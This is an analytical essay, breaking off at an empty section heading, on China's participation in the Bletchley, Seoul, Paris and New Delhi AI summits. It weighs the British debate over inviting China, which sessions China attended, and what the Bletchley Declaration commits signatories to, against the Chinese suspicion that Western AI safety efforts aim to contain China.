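# China at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits, and whether its inclusion counts against the containment reading

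## The summits and the suspicion they are said to answer

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and, increasingly, its economic uses. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and China has sent a delegation to all four.

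That record seems to count against a view common among Chinese officials and scholars, who suspect that Western talk of AI safety serves at least in part to hold their country back. Britain invited a Chinese vice minister to speak at its summit's opening session and signed the same declaration on AI risk as China, two weeks after the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. One might not expect this from a government bent on holding China back. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, noted how much of the press coverage focused on the feat of getting Beijing, Washington and the European Union to agree to one text at such a time. Either the suspicion is mistaken or an invitation proves less than it appears to, depending on exactly what these officials and scholars suspect and what the hosts let China into.

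### Who came and who signed

Each summit ended with at least one non-binding text. "Signed" in the table means the government is on the official list of countries.

| Summit | Date | Host | Highest Chinese representative | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Signed | Signed | Signed |
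| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | Delegation at the ministers' session, head not named | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | India | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Signed | Signed | Signed |

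*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union. The Seoul summit produced two texts. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Neither Seoul text lists China, although the news service MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

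The positions switched in Paris, where China signed and the United States and Britain did not. Tsinghua I-AIIG (2025), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted their absence in a headline. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text, Fortune (2026) reported. The list of endorsers in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as posted by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, also includes Britain.

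The signatures do not show a Western bloc. China did not sign the ministerial statement at Seoul, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration at Paris. But signing a non-binding text commits a government to little, and the table does not show which sessions Chinese delegates could attend or which lasting bodies, if any, admitted China afterwards. Those facts matter more to the more careful version of the suspicion.

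### What the containment reading claims

The containment reading is the view that Western AI safety rules, forums and controls serve, wholly or partly, to slow or exclude China. The word "partly" means that someone can hold this view without thinking that Western fears about AI are fake. They can believe that British ministers worry sincerely about AI-designed pathogens, and also that the remedy those ministers prefer, tests and standards written by the countries already in the lead, will keep the others behind. "Serve" can mean that somebody designed a rule to slow China, or only that the rule has this result. An invitation to a summit is evidence mainly of design, and only weak evidence of results.

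Chinese authors differ on who is doing the containing. The best-known statement comes from President Xi Jinping, who told delegates at the annual political meetings in Beijing in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", as Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2023), quoted him from the state news agency. Xi made the remark before the first AI safety summit, and it was not about AI safety. The Bangkok Post report *Xi decries US-led 'suppression' of China* put it in the context of American and allied restrictions on technology, including semiconductors and AI. The China Leadership Monitor placed it in a longer turn towards security, noting that in October 2022 Xi had for the first time given national security its own section in a report to a party congress. Suspicion of AI forums was thus one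 instance of the leadership's existing belief that the West was containing China. This helps to explain why the suspicion arose so readily, and suggests that one friendly gesture at one summit would not change it much.

Chinese writers differed over whom they suspected of using AI or its governance to gain or keep an advantage. The academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, in an article discussed by Arcesati and Creemers in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, described leadership in AI as a tool with which the United States keeps its hegemony. They wrote that China should counter a US-led "Technology Democratic Alliance" with regional organisations of its own. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua University report on trends in the global governance of AI security, wrote that the United States, Europe and other developed countries regard building "soft rules" as a way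 to gain an advantage. Their report was mostly about military AI, so the remark applies to the summits only by analogy. The state magazine Beijing Review published the concern that both countries and companies with a lead in AI would try to keep it by setting the rules.

How much the British invitation counts against the charge of containment depends on who is said to be containing China. If it is the United States, the invitation is evidence about the British government, and it bears on American intentions only so far as the United States could have blocked it or stayed away. The United States did neither, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department writes the chip rules, shared the opening stage with Wu. If it is "the West" as a whole, the invitation is much more direct evidence against the charge.

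### Why it was plausible by the autumn of 2023

The main reason for this suspicion was US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of these chips, so the controls also limit what Chinese companies can build, though with some delay and leakage. Washington justified the controls on national security grounds, in particular the risk that China's military would use the technology. That justification may well be sincere, but the controls slow Chinese AI development whatever their motive. Observers outside China talked this way too. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that "we've declared something close to economic war on China",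 above all on AI. Arcesati observed that pessimistic readings like Huang and Yao's became more common in China once the chip restrictions began.

Britain's own conduct also gave the suspicion some support. Chatham House noted in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) that a government strategy paper that year had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and that Britain had already excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. The strategy paper also left room for constructive relations with Beijing, and Chatham House thought the invitation to Bletchley was consistent with that.

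The guest list stayed open for months. In September, Bradford (2023) wrote that the biggest decision facing British officials was whether to invite China or hold a more exclusive gathering for the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, and similar states. A former British prime minister publicly opposed the invitation. The G7 announced its own code of conduct for AI two days before Bletchley, and Henshall described Washington's preferred approach as keeping advanced AI for its allies, using export restrictions against rivals, and then coordinating within the smaller group. A Chinese reader could have drawn most of the containment reading from the British and American press, without hearing it from Beijing.

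The suspicion also draws on *huayuquan*, a Chinese policy term with no exact English equivalent. Usually translated as discourse power, it is the ability to set the concepts and rules that others accept. (The last syllable can mean either "right" or "power", so the term covers both being allowed to speak and getting others to accept what one says.) On this view, a forum can be open to everyone and still favour whoever wrote the agenda. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on those who build it. If the organisers had started from unequal access to computing power, different countries would have had to explain themselves. Chinese interest in rule-making also went beyond complaint. *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (Lu Chuanying, Tian Li and colleagues, 2023), a report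 on building international rules for AI from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, devoted a whole chapter to how China could take part in writing them. Critics of Beijing view its own AI diplomacy similarly, and *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (The Strategist, 2026) called it largely self-serving. That may be true, but the Chinese suspicion could be true as well, since both sides can compete to set the rules.

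China responded with the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short statement of principles that Xi announced on 18 October, a day after the new chip rules and two weeks before Bletchley. In the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Beijing asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", and supports discussions within the United Nations on an international body to govern the technology. Beijing also calls for testing based on levels of risk and for AI that stays under human control. The dispute was therefore over who would define safety and in which forum, not over safety as a goal.

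Suspicion is not the only Chinese attitude. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), in the magazine AI Frontiers, looked at 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI, several of them openly hostile to the Chinese government, and found that 85% took no position for or against. This is decent evidence that Chinese technology media do not dismiss AI safety as a trick. It is weaker evidence about the containment reading, because only 43% of the sources mentioned US-China competition and some editors had cut the passages that named China as a threat, which were the ones most likely to make readers suspicious. Suspicion also does not prevent support for taking part in the summits. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, complained in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025) of consistent US efforts to block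 China's technological progress, but also cited China's presence at Bletchley and its signature there as proof of good faith.

### Two versions, and what each predicts

Much of the disagreement about what Bletchley proves comes from running together a strong and a layered version of the containment reading.

The strong version of the containment reading holds that the West means to shut China out of AI governance altogether. If that were so, China would not be invited to the summits, and so would not attend sessions, sign anything or become a member of anything. A single genuine invitation therefore counts heavily against this version. Its defenders can legitimately reply that the invitation was a tactical exception that served the host's short-term purposes and left the wider policy of exclusion in place. But exceptions ought to stop once they have served their purpose, and the presence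 of a Chinese delegation at four summits in a row weakens the reply.

In the layered version of the containment reading, Western governments include China in general discussions but exclude it from substantive work. China would therefore be invited to the broad gathering. Its delegates would attend the plenaries and general discussions, while a smaller group met without them. China would sign declarations of principle but not texts in which governments arrange practical work. It might get a seat on an advisory panel, but not on the bodies that test models or agree on testing methods.

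This version is harder to refute, but it becomes impossible to refute if its proponents treat every inclusion of China as talk and every exclusion as substance. They have to say in advance what evidence would count against it, such as a Chinese seat in a network of testing institutes or a place at the leaders' meeting on the same terms as Japan or Singapore.

Governments share sensitive technical work with allies first, whatever they think of China, and this could also explain much of what the layered version predicts. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check which other countries were left out. *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement on testing new AI models that the UK government published from Bletchley's second day, lists ten countries and the EU. Eighteen of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration are missing from it, including India, Brazil, Israel and Switzerland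 as well as China, so the smaller group did not single China out. But China was the only one of the eighteen that anybody ranked beside the United States as a developer of frontier AI, and its absence from an agreement about testing frontier AI needs more explanation than Switzerland's does.

The four kinds of evidence also differ in strength. Hosts decide whom to invite and who may enter each session, so invitations and session access are fairly direct evidence of what the hosts wanted. A signature depends on both the hosts and China. China's missing name at Seoul could reflect a text drafted without it or a decision in Beijing not to sign, and the list of signatories alone doesn't show which. Membership in a network of state-backed AI safety institutes requires an institute to admit, and Chinese institutions launched their counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only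 around the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (Concordia AI, 2025). China's absence from the network before then is therefore weaker evidence of exclusion than its absence afterward.

The chip rules are separate from the invitations, sessions, signatures and memberships. A country can attend every meeting and still be unable to buy the hardware it would need to build the systems under discussion. Any judgement on China's inclusion therefore has to consider the restrictions in force at the same time.

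## How Britain decided to invite China

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023 without a guest list. He spoke of a summit for "like-minded" countries, which seemed to exclude China, but in September his government confirmed it had invited China. Ministers explained the decision mostly to British critics, and those explanations are the best public evidence of what they wanted from China's presence.

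### From "like-minded" countries to China

Calls to include China came over the summer of 2023. On 21 August Darren Jones, a Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons business and trade committee, wrote that China "ought to be" at the summit, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023). He also proposed a standing club of the most advanced AI nations, modelled on the G7, with China and the technology companies as members, and said the summit should at least agree on this. He conceded that tension between the US and China would keep military AI off the agenda.

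Two days later Max Tegmark told O'Callaghan (2023), in *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance*, that a summit without China "may make things worse", because Beijing could conclude that Britain and the West were trying to weaponise AI against it. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce risks from AI, therefore supported the invitation partly to prevent that suspicion. If British officials thought the same way, Chinese observers who already suspected containment would have some grounds for discounting the invitation. Neither Sunak nor his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, gave this reason when defending the decision.

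At the end of August, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to invite "as wide a range of countries as possible", WiredGov reported. The same committee report also called for Britain to join like-minded democracies in protecting one another against states and others who would use AI against liberal values, according to Bloomberg's *UK MPs Propose Allies Form AI Union to Guard Against Adversaries* (2023). The committee evidently considered a forum open to all compatible with a separate one for allies. This is close to layered inclusion, and the committee recommended it before the government had announced any invitation to China.

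There is less evidence about what Britain's allies wanted. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, an undated web summary, describes resistance from Japan, the United States and the European Union, and a British government looking for a way to involve China without upsetting them, perhaps by limiting China to policy discussions. The summary is anonymous and names no officials, so it is weak evidence. It is consistent, though, with Washington's preference for working through smaller groups of allies, and with Chatham House's remark about an underlying expectation that Britain would align more closely with the American approach to China. If the summary is right, Britain considered a limited role for China at least partly to placate its allies. Any objections did not stop the United States from taking part, and the White House announced in late October that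 Vice President Kamala Harris would attend.

The decision became harder to defend at home in September. Cleverly had just become the first British foreign secretary in five years to visit China when news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher earlier in the year on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher said he was completely innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case two years later. Some Conservative MPs demanded that the government formally classify China as a "threat", HuffPost UK reported. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing had sanctioned, argued in Channel 4 News' *'I don't believe [China] should be at the AI summit'* (2023) on 11 September that China should not attend the Bletchley summit.

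Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September. He argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. He tied this to the government's existing policy on China of protecting British institutions and infrastructure, aligning with partners, and engaging where that served the national interest. *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Downing Street was still working out with Beijing how China would take part. When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman avoided saying so. The spokesman called China an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and said it was right to engage only when this was in the interest of the British public.

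Around the same time, the Guardian reported that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed the report, along with comments from Chinese experts who thought London was giving in to the China hawks in Parliament. The spy case may well have hardened the plan, but it probably wasn't its only source, given what the Commons committee had recommended in August. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, says in *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit* that Cleverly confirmed an invitation to "parts of the summit". By 26 October, Forrest and Devlin (2023) were reporting in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* that the split was settled. Chinese officials would take part on the first day, and the second would be for like-minded countries, which had been Sunak's original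 phrase.

In October MPs were still questioning the government about security. On 17 October, the day Washington tightened its chip rules, Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, repeated Cleverly's reasoning almost word for word in a written answer (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023). He added that the government had "determined that it is in our national interest" to invite China. An MP also asked whether the government had invited BGI, a Chinese genetics company. Scully replied on 23 October that there would be only about 100 participants and that the government had weighed national security in choosing them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

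### The letter and the speech of 26 October

On the morning of 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted the invitation, as reported in LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). He expected China to attend but said the government would wait and see.

In a speech at the Royal Society the same day (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*), Sunak said he knew some people would have excluded China, but that a serious strategy for AI meant "at least trying to engage" every leading AI power. He promised only to try, and did not say what China would do in return. He also announced the British AI Safety Institute and said it would make its work available to the world. He said AI companies had already trusted Britain with privileged access to their models, and that he hoped to work with "partners" on making systems safe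 before release. The British government was therefore inviting China to talk about risks while building a closer arrangement with mostly American companies.

Former prime minister Liz Truss published a letter to Sunak after the speech asking him to reconsider the invitation, but he went ahead. In the final week before Bletchley, China's inclusion depended on whether it chose to attend. Sunak admitted that he could not be completely certain it would, and four days later Chatham House thought Beijing was keeping open the option of a last-minute withdrawal, particularly after the new chip rules.

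### The case for inviting China

Ministers argued that the dangers of frontier AI cross borders and that China is one of the few countries that could build dangerous systems, so a plan that excluded it would leave much of the danger in place. Few of their critics disputed either premise. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, added in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that it would not be safe to have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world. Petropoulos went further in *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless*, and saw barely any reason to hold the conversation unless China agreed to rules.

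This shows that China has to be involved at some stage, but not that it had to be at the first meeting. A critic could reasonably have proposed that the democracies meet first and bring China in later. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) held a small expert workshop on the summit, without government involvement, where several participants argued for inviting China at once. GovAI researchers Garfinkel and Heim set out that argument in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*

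According to this argument, the summit might be the only productive forum open to China. The G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich market economies) and any meetings called by the United States would probably exclude it by default, and the United Nations might move too slowly. Chinese policy on advanced AI was still unusually open to influence, but would become less so as Beijing issued its own regulations and statements. China would also be more likely to adopt a framework if it could legitimately see itself as one of the creators, which would be harder if it joined at the second or third summit. Export controls were no substitute for inviting China, because they would probably only delay its ability to build high-risk models.

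Whether the invitation could wait depends on the claim that China's openness would not last, which is also the hardest claim to check. The participants had some evidence of Chinese interest in AI safety. Several prominent Chinese academics had signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and Fynn Heide, a GovAI scholar who worked on Chinese AI policy, argued that the summit could influence China for the better. Events that autumn suggest that China was already becoming less open. Its delegation arrived at Bletchley with its own position, the Global AI Governance Initiative.

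Garfinkel and Heim also recorded the drawbacks. One participant disagreed with inviting China because its presence could make the summit less productive. Other governments and organisations might be less keen to come, there would be more disagreement, and people might speak less freely on some topics in front of Chinese representatives. Garfinkel and Heim thought that side meetings among smaller groups would partly solve this. They made the most careful published case for including China, and even they expected some discussions to take place without it. A Chinese observer who was later excluded from a session at Bletchley could not tell from this alone whether the hosts wanted to hold China back or were trying to get everyone else to attend.

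### The case against

City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* reproduced much of Truss's letter. She argued that Beijing regards AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" and had already used technology to oppress millions of people. She thought Britain's decision to remove Huawei from its 5G networks should have guided the guest list. She also argued that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law.

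The Huawei comparison is the weakest of these points. Equipment inside a phone network can give its maker access and leave the network's owner dependent on that maker, while a seat in a plenary session does neither, provided the hosts keep sensitive material out of the room. The worry that China would break its promises is more serious. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) told reporters and delegates after the summit that some people had said he shouldn't invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "Both were wrong." But Truss had doubted that China would abide by an agreement, not that it would sign one, and its signature doesn't settle whether it will comply. Her objection is weakened by the fact that the Bletchley Declaration was non-binding, so China could hardly exploit it by cheating. That also makes China's signature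 weaker evidence that the invitation succeeded.

Truss's point about state control bears on a real drawback of inviting China. Bradford had warned in September that with China present the summit could no longer address governments' use of AI for domestic surveillance. If so, the invitation ruled out discussion of what worried Truss most. Ministers never really answered this. They had defined the summit around frontier AI, and Scully's written answer gave biological and cyber attacks as the examples of misuse, so they could say that surveillance belonged in other meetings.

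Duncan Smith objected to engaging with China in principle. He told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world", and that until Britain recognised it as a threat, "engaging with them only makes us look weak". He also said that the government's stance smelled of appeasement. Bob Seely, a Conservative member of the Commons foreign affairs committee, also wanted a tougher policy on Beijing, but he told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news". He accepted that China might find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started. He expected open and closed societies to compete over AI for the allegiance of countries in between, such as India.

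*China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, published on Air Street Press by a London venture capital firm that invests in AI, described the government's preparations to invite China as a change of course. Air Street argued that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions, especially before they had settled many of the issues among themselves. It took the calls for China's involvement as a sign that proposals for global AI governance were not serious.

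Air Street and the GovAI participants disagreed mainly about whether the democracies should agree on principles before bringing China in. Doing so would probably produce stronger principles, but on GovAI's account China would be more inclined to reject them. China would be more likely to sign if it were included from the beginning, but the text would have to be one it could accept. The better choice depends on how much China's agreement to a weaker text is worth, and in the autumn of 2023 neither side had much evidence on that.

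These critics distrusted the Chinese government and did not want it at the summit, but none of them said the aim should be to slow down Chinese AI. Their objections fit the part of the containment reading about exclusion, and give little support to the part about holding back China's development.

### What Britain's reasons show

Ministers justified the invitation by its benefits to Britain. Cleverly talked about the safety of the British public and Scully about the national interest. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Commons after the summit that a government must ultimately do what is right for the British people. None of them made Beijing's argument that China had a right to help write rules that would affect it, so their statements are poor evidence of goodwill toward China.

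They are not strong evidence against it either. The ministers were responding to hawks in their own party and to questions about spies, and a minister in that position will appeal to the national interest whatever else he has in mind. Sunak would probably have said much the same if he had felt warmly towards Beijing.

Prudence explains the public record best. A government that believes a rival's mistakes could kill its citizens has a reason to discuss them with that rival, even one it doesn't otherwise trust. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar point when he told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 while on bad terms. Prudence also lasts longer than goodwill, because the reason for it remains as long as China is a leading AI power. This motive counts fully against the strong version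 of the containment reading but very little against the layered version. A prudent government can want to discuss dangers with China while sharing model access and testing methods only with allies, and can want a rival to develop AI both carefully and slowly.

Some evidence suggests that Britain also had tactical reasons for inviting China. Chatham House pointed to Britain's ambition to lead on AI regulation and become a technology "superpower", and observed that China's presence would help at a summit that several G7 leaders were going to miss. Those absences can hardly explain an invitation that Cleverly had confirmed almost six weeks earlier, but a general wish for a grander summit could. Sunak's evident pride in the Chinese signature fits this too. However, the political risk he accepted counts against a purely tactical explanation. After the spy case became public, he had an easy excuse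 to drop the idea, but he chose to quarrel with a former prime minister and a former party leader instead. That suggests China's attendance mattered to him, though it doesn't show whether he cared more about safety or about the standing of his summit. Britain did reduce the political risk by limiting China to the first day.

The dispute over inviting China fits poorly with any version of the containment reading that treats the West as one actor. Influential people in Britain publicly argued for keeping China out, but they lost. The prime minister, a Labour committee chair and at least one Conservative hawk supported the invitation. If the account of allied resistance is accurate, Britain also disagreed with the United States, Japan and the European Union.

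A defender of the layered version can reply that the British were arguing only about whether to admit China to the summit. The Commons committee wanted a separate arrangement among democracies, GovAI researchers expected side meetings, and Downing Street reserved the second day for like-minded countries. Jones came closest to asking for more when he proposed a club of leading AI nations that would include China, but the government did not take up his idea at Bletchley. The West was divided, but mostly over whether to include China at all, and much less over keeping some of the work among like-minded countries.

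### Later judgments

Donelan told MPs on 9 November, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), that sceptics had said China would not come, then that it would not sign, then that it would not agree to continue collaborating. She said it had done all three. The last claim was premature, since China's name was missing from the ministerial statement at Seoul six months later. None of the MPs who questioned her that day attacked the invitation. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, said that getting the United States, the EU and China to agree a text was a considerable achievement. The complaints about the guest list came from Scottish National Party MPs, who objected that the government had left out Britain's devolved administrations, and from a Labour MP, who asked why the creative industries had not been given a place.

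Outside experts mostly favoured the invitation but expected less from it. Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technological capabilities at George Washington University, told Henshall that it was "so important" to have invited one of the two major developers of frontier models. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, saw the invitation and the declaration as a clear sign of progress. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security was more doubtful. He said that American diplomats often complain that China subordinates shared problems such as climate change to its rivalry with the United States, and that joining safety talks might just give Beijing time to develop its own AI. His suspicion is nearly the same as the Chinese one, except that China is the party using safety for advantage.

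The fullest later endorsement came in October 2024 from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) called the invitation a "politically challenging but ultimately correct decision". Singer pointed out that Chinese leaders by then repeatedly praised Bletchley, that concern about catastrophic risks had grown among Chinese AI specialists since the summit, and that a major Communist Party policy document in 2024 had linked AI safety to national security. This is good evidence that Britain had found a subject China was willing to discuss, but weaker evidence that the invitation changed anything in Beijing, because Chinese scientists were already voicing such concerns before Bletchley and Singer does not try to separate the summit's effect from other causes. Although he strongly supported engagement, he also advised Britain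 to examine technical exchanges carefully in case they enhanced China's AI capabilities.

On 17 July 2026 Xi told an audience in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's comment *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted that observers viewed the organisation as a rival to American-led efforts. The GovAI participants had hoped that an early invitation would make China more willing to adopt shared frameworks. China got the invitation and set up a separate organisation anyway. The participants may have overestimated what a summit could do, or a place on the first day may not have been enough to make China feel like a co-creator.

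## What China could attend and what it signed at Bletchley

China was probably included in slightly more of the Bletchley summit than the first day. On 1 November 2023 Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary, a Chinese scientist chaired one of the roundtables, and China joined the Bletchley Declaration. On 2 November Sunak convened a smaller group that did not include China, and that group agreed to test new AI models before release. Wu seems to have spent part of that day in a separate meeting of ministers, though most reporters missed this.

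Britain had settled the summit's outline by 16 October, when it published the official programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) later described the two sessions Sunak would host.

| Session | Subject | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Opening plenary, 1 November | Statements by leading AI nations | Wu spoke |
| Eight roundtables, 1 November | Risks of frontier AI and what to do about them | Delegates took part; a Chinese scientist chaired one |
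| Sunak's first session, 2 November | International priorities for the next five years | Not among the expected participants |
| Sunak's second session, 2 November | Testing new models | Not among the participants |
| Ministers' meeting, 2 November | Next steps | Wu probably attended |

### The first day

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, opened the programme, followed by speakers from "nations at the frontier of AI development". Britain gave Wu one of these speeches, alongside the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and so treated China as one of the countries that build the most advanced AI.

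Wu said that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to the official translation that Coulter, Sandle and James quoted for Reuters. He called on governments to share knowledge about AI and make it available "on open source terms", so that anyone could download and adapt it. He also offered China's help in building an international mechanism to govern AI, with what Reuters reported as "global participation", Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* as "universal participation", and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* as "broad participation". He evidently wanted to include more than a group of leading countries, but the translations don't support a more exact reading.

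Much of Wu's speech came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier. Concordia AI reported that Wu asked for stronger management of technological risks and for AI to stay under human control. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reports that he also wanted the Global South to have more say.

Bill Drexel, the think-tank analyst, told Henshall that the line about equal rights alluded to the American chip controls. This is an inference, but a good one, because the initiative pairs the same claim with opposition to "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as quoted in IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Hall and Ray reported in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that Raimondo, whose department had just tightened the chip controls, told the same audience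 that countries should look for global solutions "even as nations compete vigorously". Neither speaker seems to have mentioned chips by name.

Vice Minister Wu's call for open source was hard to reconcile with the conclusions of a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI, which Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the same day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the chairs, records one of the roundtable's conclusions as being that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities once it is released, and that this deserved particular concern. Zeng was summarising a discussion and did not speak for Beijing, so this does not show a split in the Chinese position. It suggests, though, that the argument over open models did not simply set China against the West. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*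 (Cuéllar, 2023) also describes delegates disagreeing about open models.

The other roundtables covered the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, loss of control, and what companies should do before building more capable models. Besides officials, the Chinese participants included people from Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It isn't clear which of them attended which roundtable.

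Testing was one of the subjects discussed that day. The roundtable on misuse, chaired by a Canadian minister, concluded that governments, industry and experts had to work together, "especially on testing". Another, chaired by Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, named a coordinated approach to evaluating frontier models as a priority for the coming year. Its summary added that cooperation was necessary even where political systems differ. So Britain kept China out of the meeting where governments and companies made plans for testing, but not out of all discussion of the subject.

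### What the declaration says

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, first covers AI already in use in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice, and mentions bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content. It then turns to frontier AI, where the signatories worry about deliberate misuse and about people failing to control systems that do not do what their makers intended. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and say the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

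The signatories say much less about what they will do in response. They "resolve" to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of safety research and keep a global dialogue going. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies in their own countries. The text uses the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times in total. The signatories set no deadlines, though they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

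The declaration places no binding duty on governments and sets no penalty for ignoring it. It says that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through tests, and it lists testing tools among the things that national policies should cover. But no government promises to test models itself, share the results or give anyone access before release. The declaration doesn't mention computing power, export controls or military AI. It also leaves out chips, which suited Washington, and state surveillance, which suited Beijing.

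The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a critique calling the declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and no advance on earlier principles from UNESCO and the OECD. That seems a fair description of the declaration's undertakings, but harsh on its statements about risk. The OECD's principles date from 2019, well before the models that worried people at Bletchley. It was new for China and the United States to agree in writing that such models might cause a catastrophe, even if neither promised to do much about it.

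### Whose language it was

The declaration's framing is British. "Frontier AI" was the summit's chosen subject, and the call for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation echoes the title of the British government's white paper on AI from earlier that year. The signatories also look ahead to more AI safety summits, a series Britain had just started. China also accepted a reference to "human rights and fundamental freedoms", a small concession because very similar words appear in the United Nations Charter.

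Other passages are close to Chinese positions. The declaration says twice that approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which fits Beijing's insistence that each country govern AI in its own way. It also mentions the digital divide, the development gap and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, all themes of the Chinese delegation. The declaration's concern about control matches the Chinese initiative's demand that AI remain under human control, and both texts favour sorting AI systems by level of risk.

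None of this proves that Chinese negotiators wrote those passages. India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria also signed, and they had their own reasons to want language on development. According to Gale and Xing, governments had agreed the text before the summit opened, so there was probably some bargaining, but without the drafts outsiders cannot tell who asked for what. China did not get an affirmation of an equal right to develop AI, an endorsement of open source, or support for the talks on a new United Nations institution that its own initiative had backed. The declaration refers several times to "existing international fora", which could mean the United Nations or the G7.

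China also signed a sentence that is in some tension with its objection to exclusive groups. The declaration supports an "internationally inclusive" research network that includes "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". Plurilateral means among a limited number of countries. Beijing could reasonably answer that it accepted such groups as parts of something inclusive, not as substitutes for it. Still, the text allowed for a smaller group, and one met the next day.

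### What signing cost and gained China

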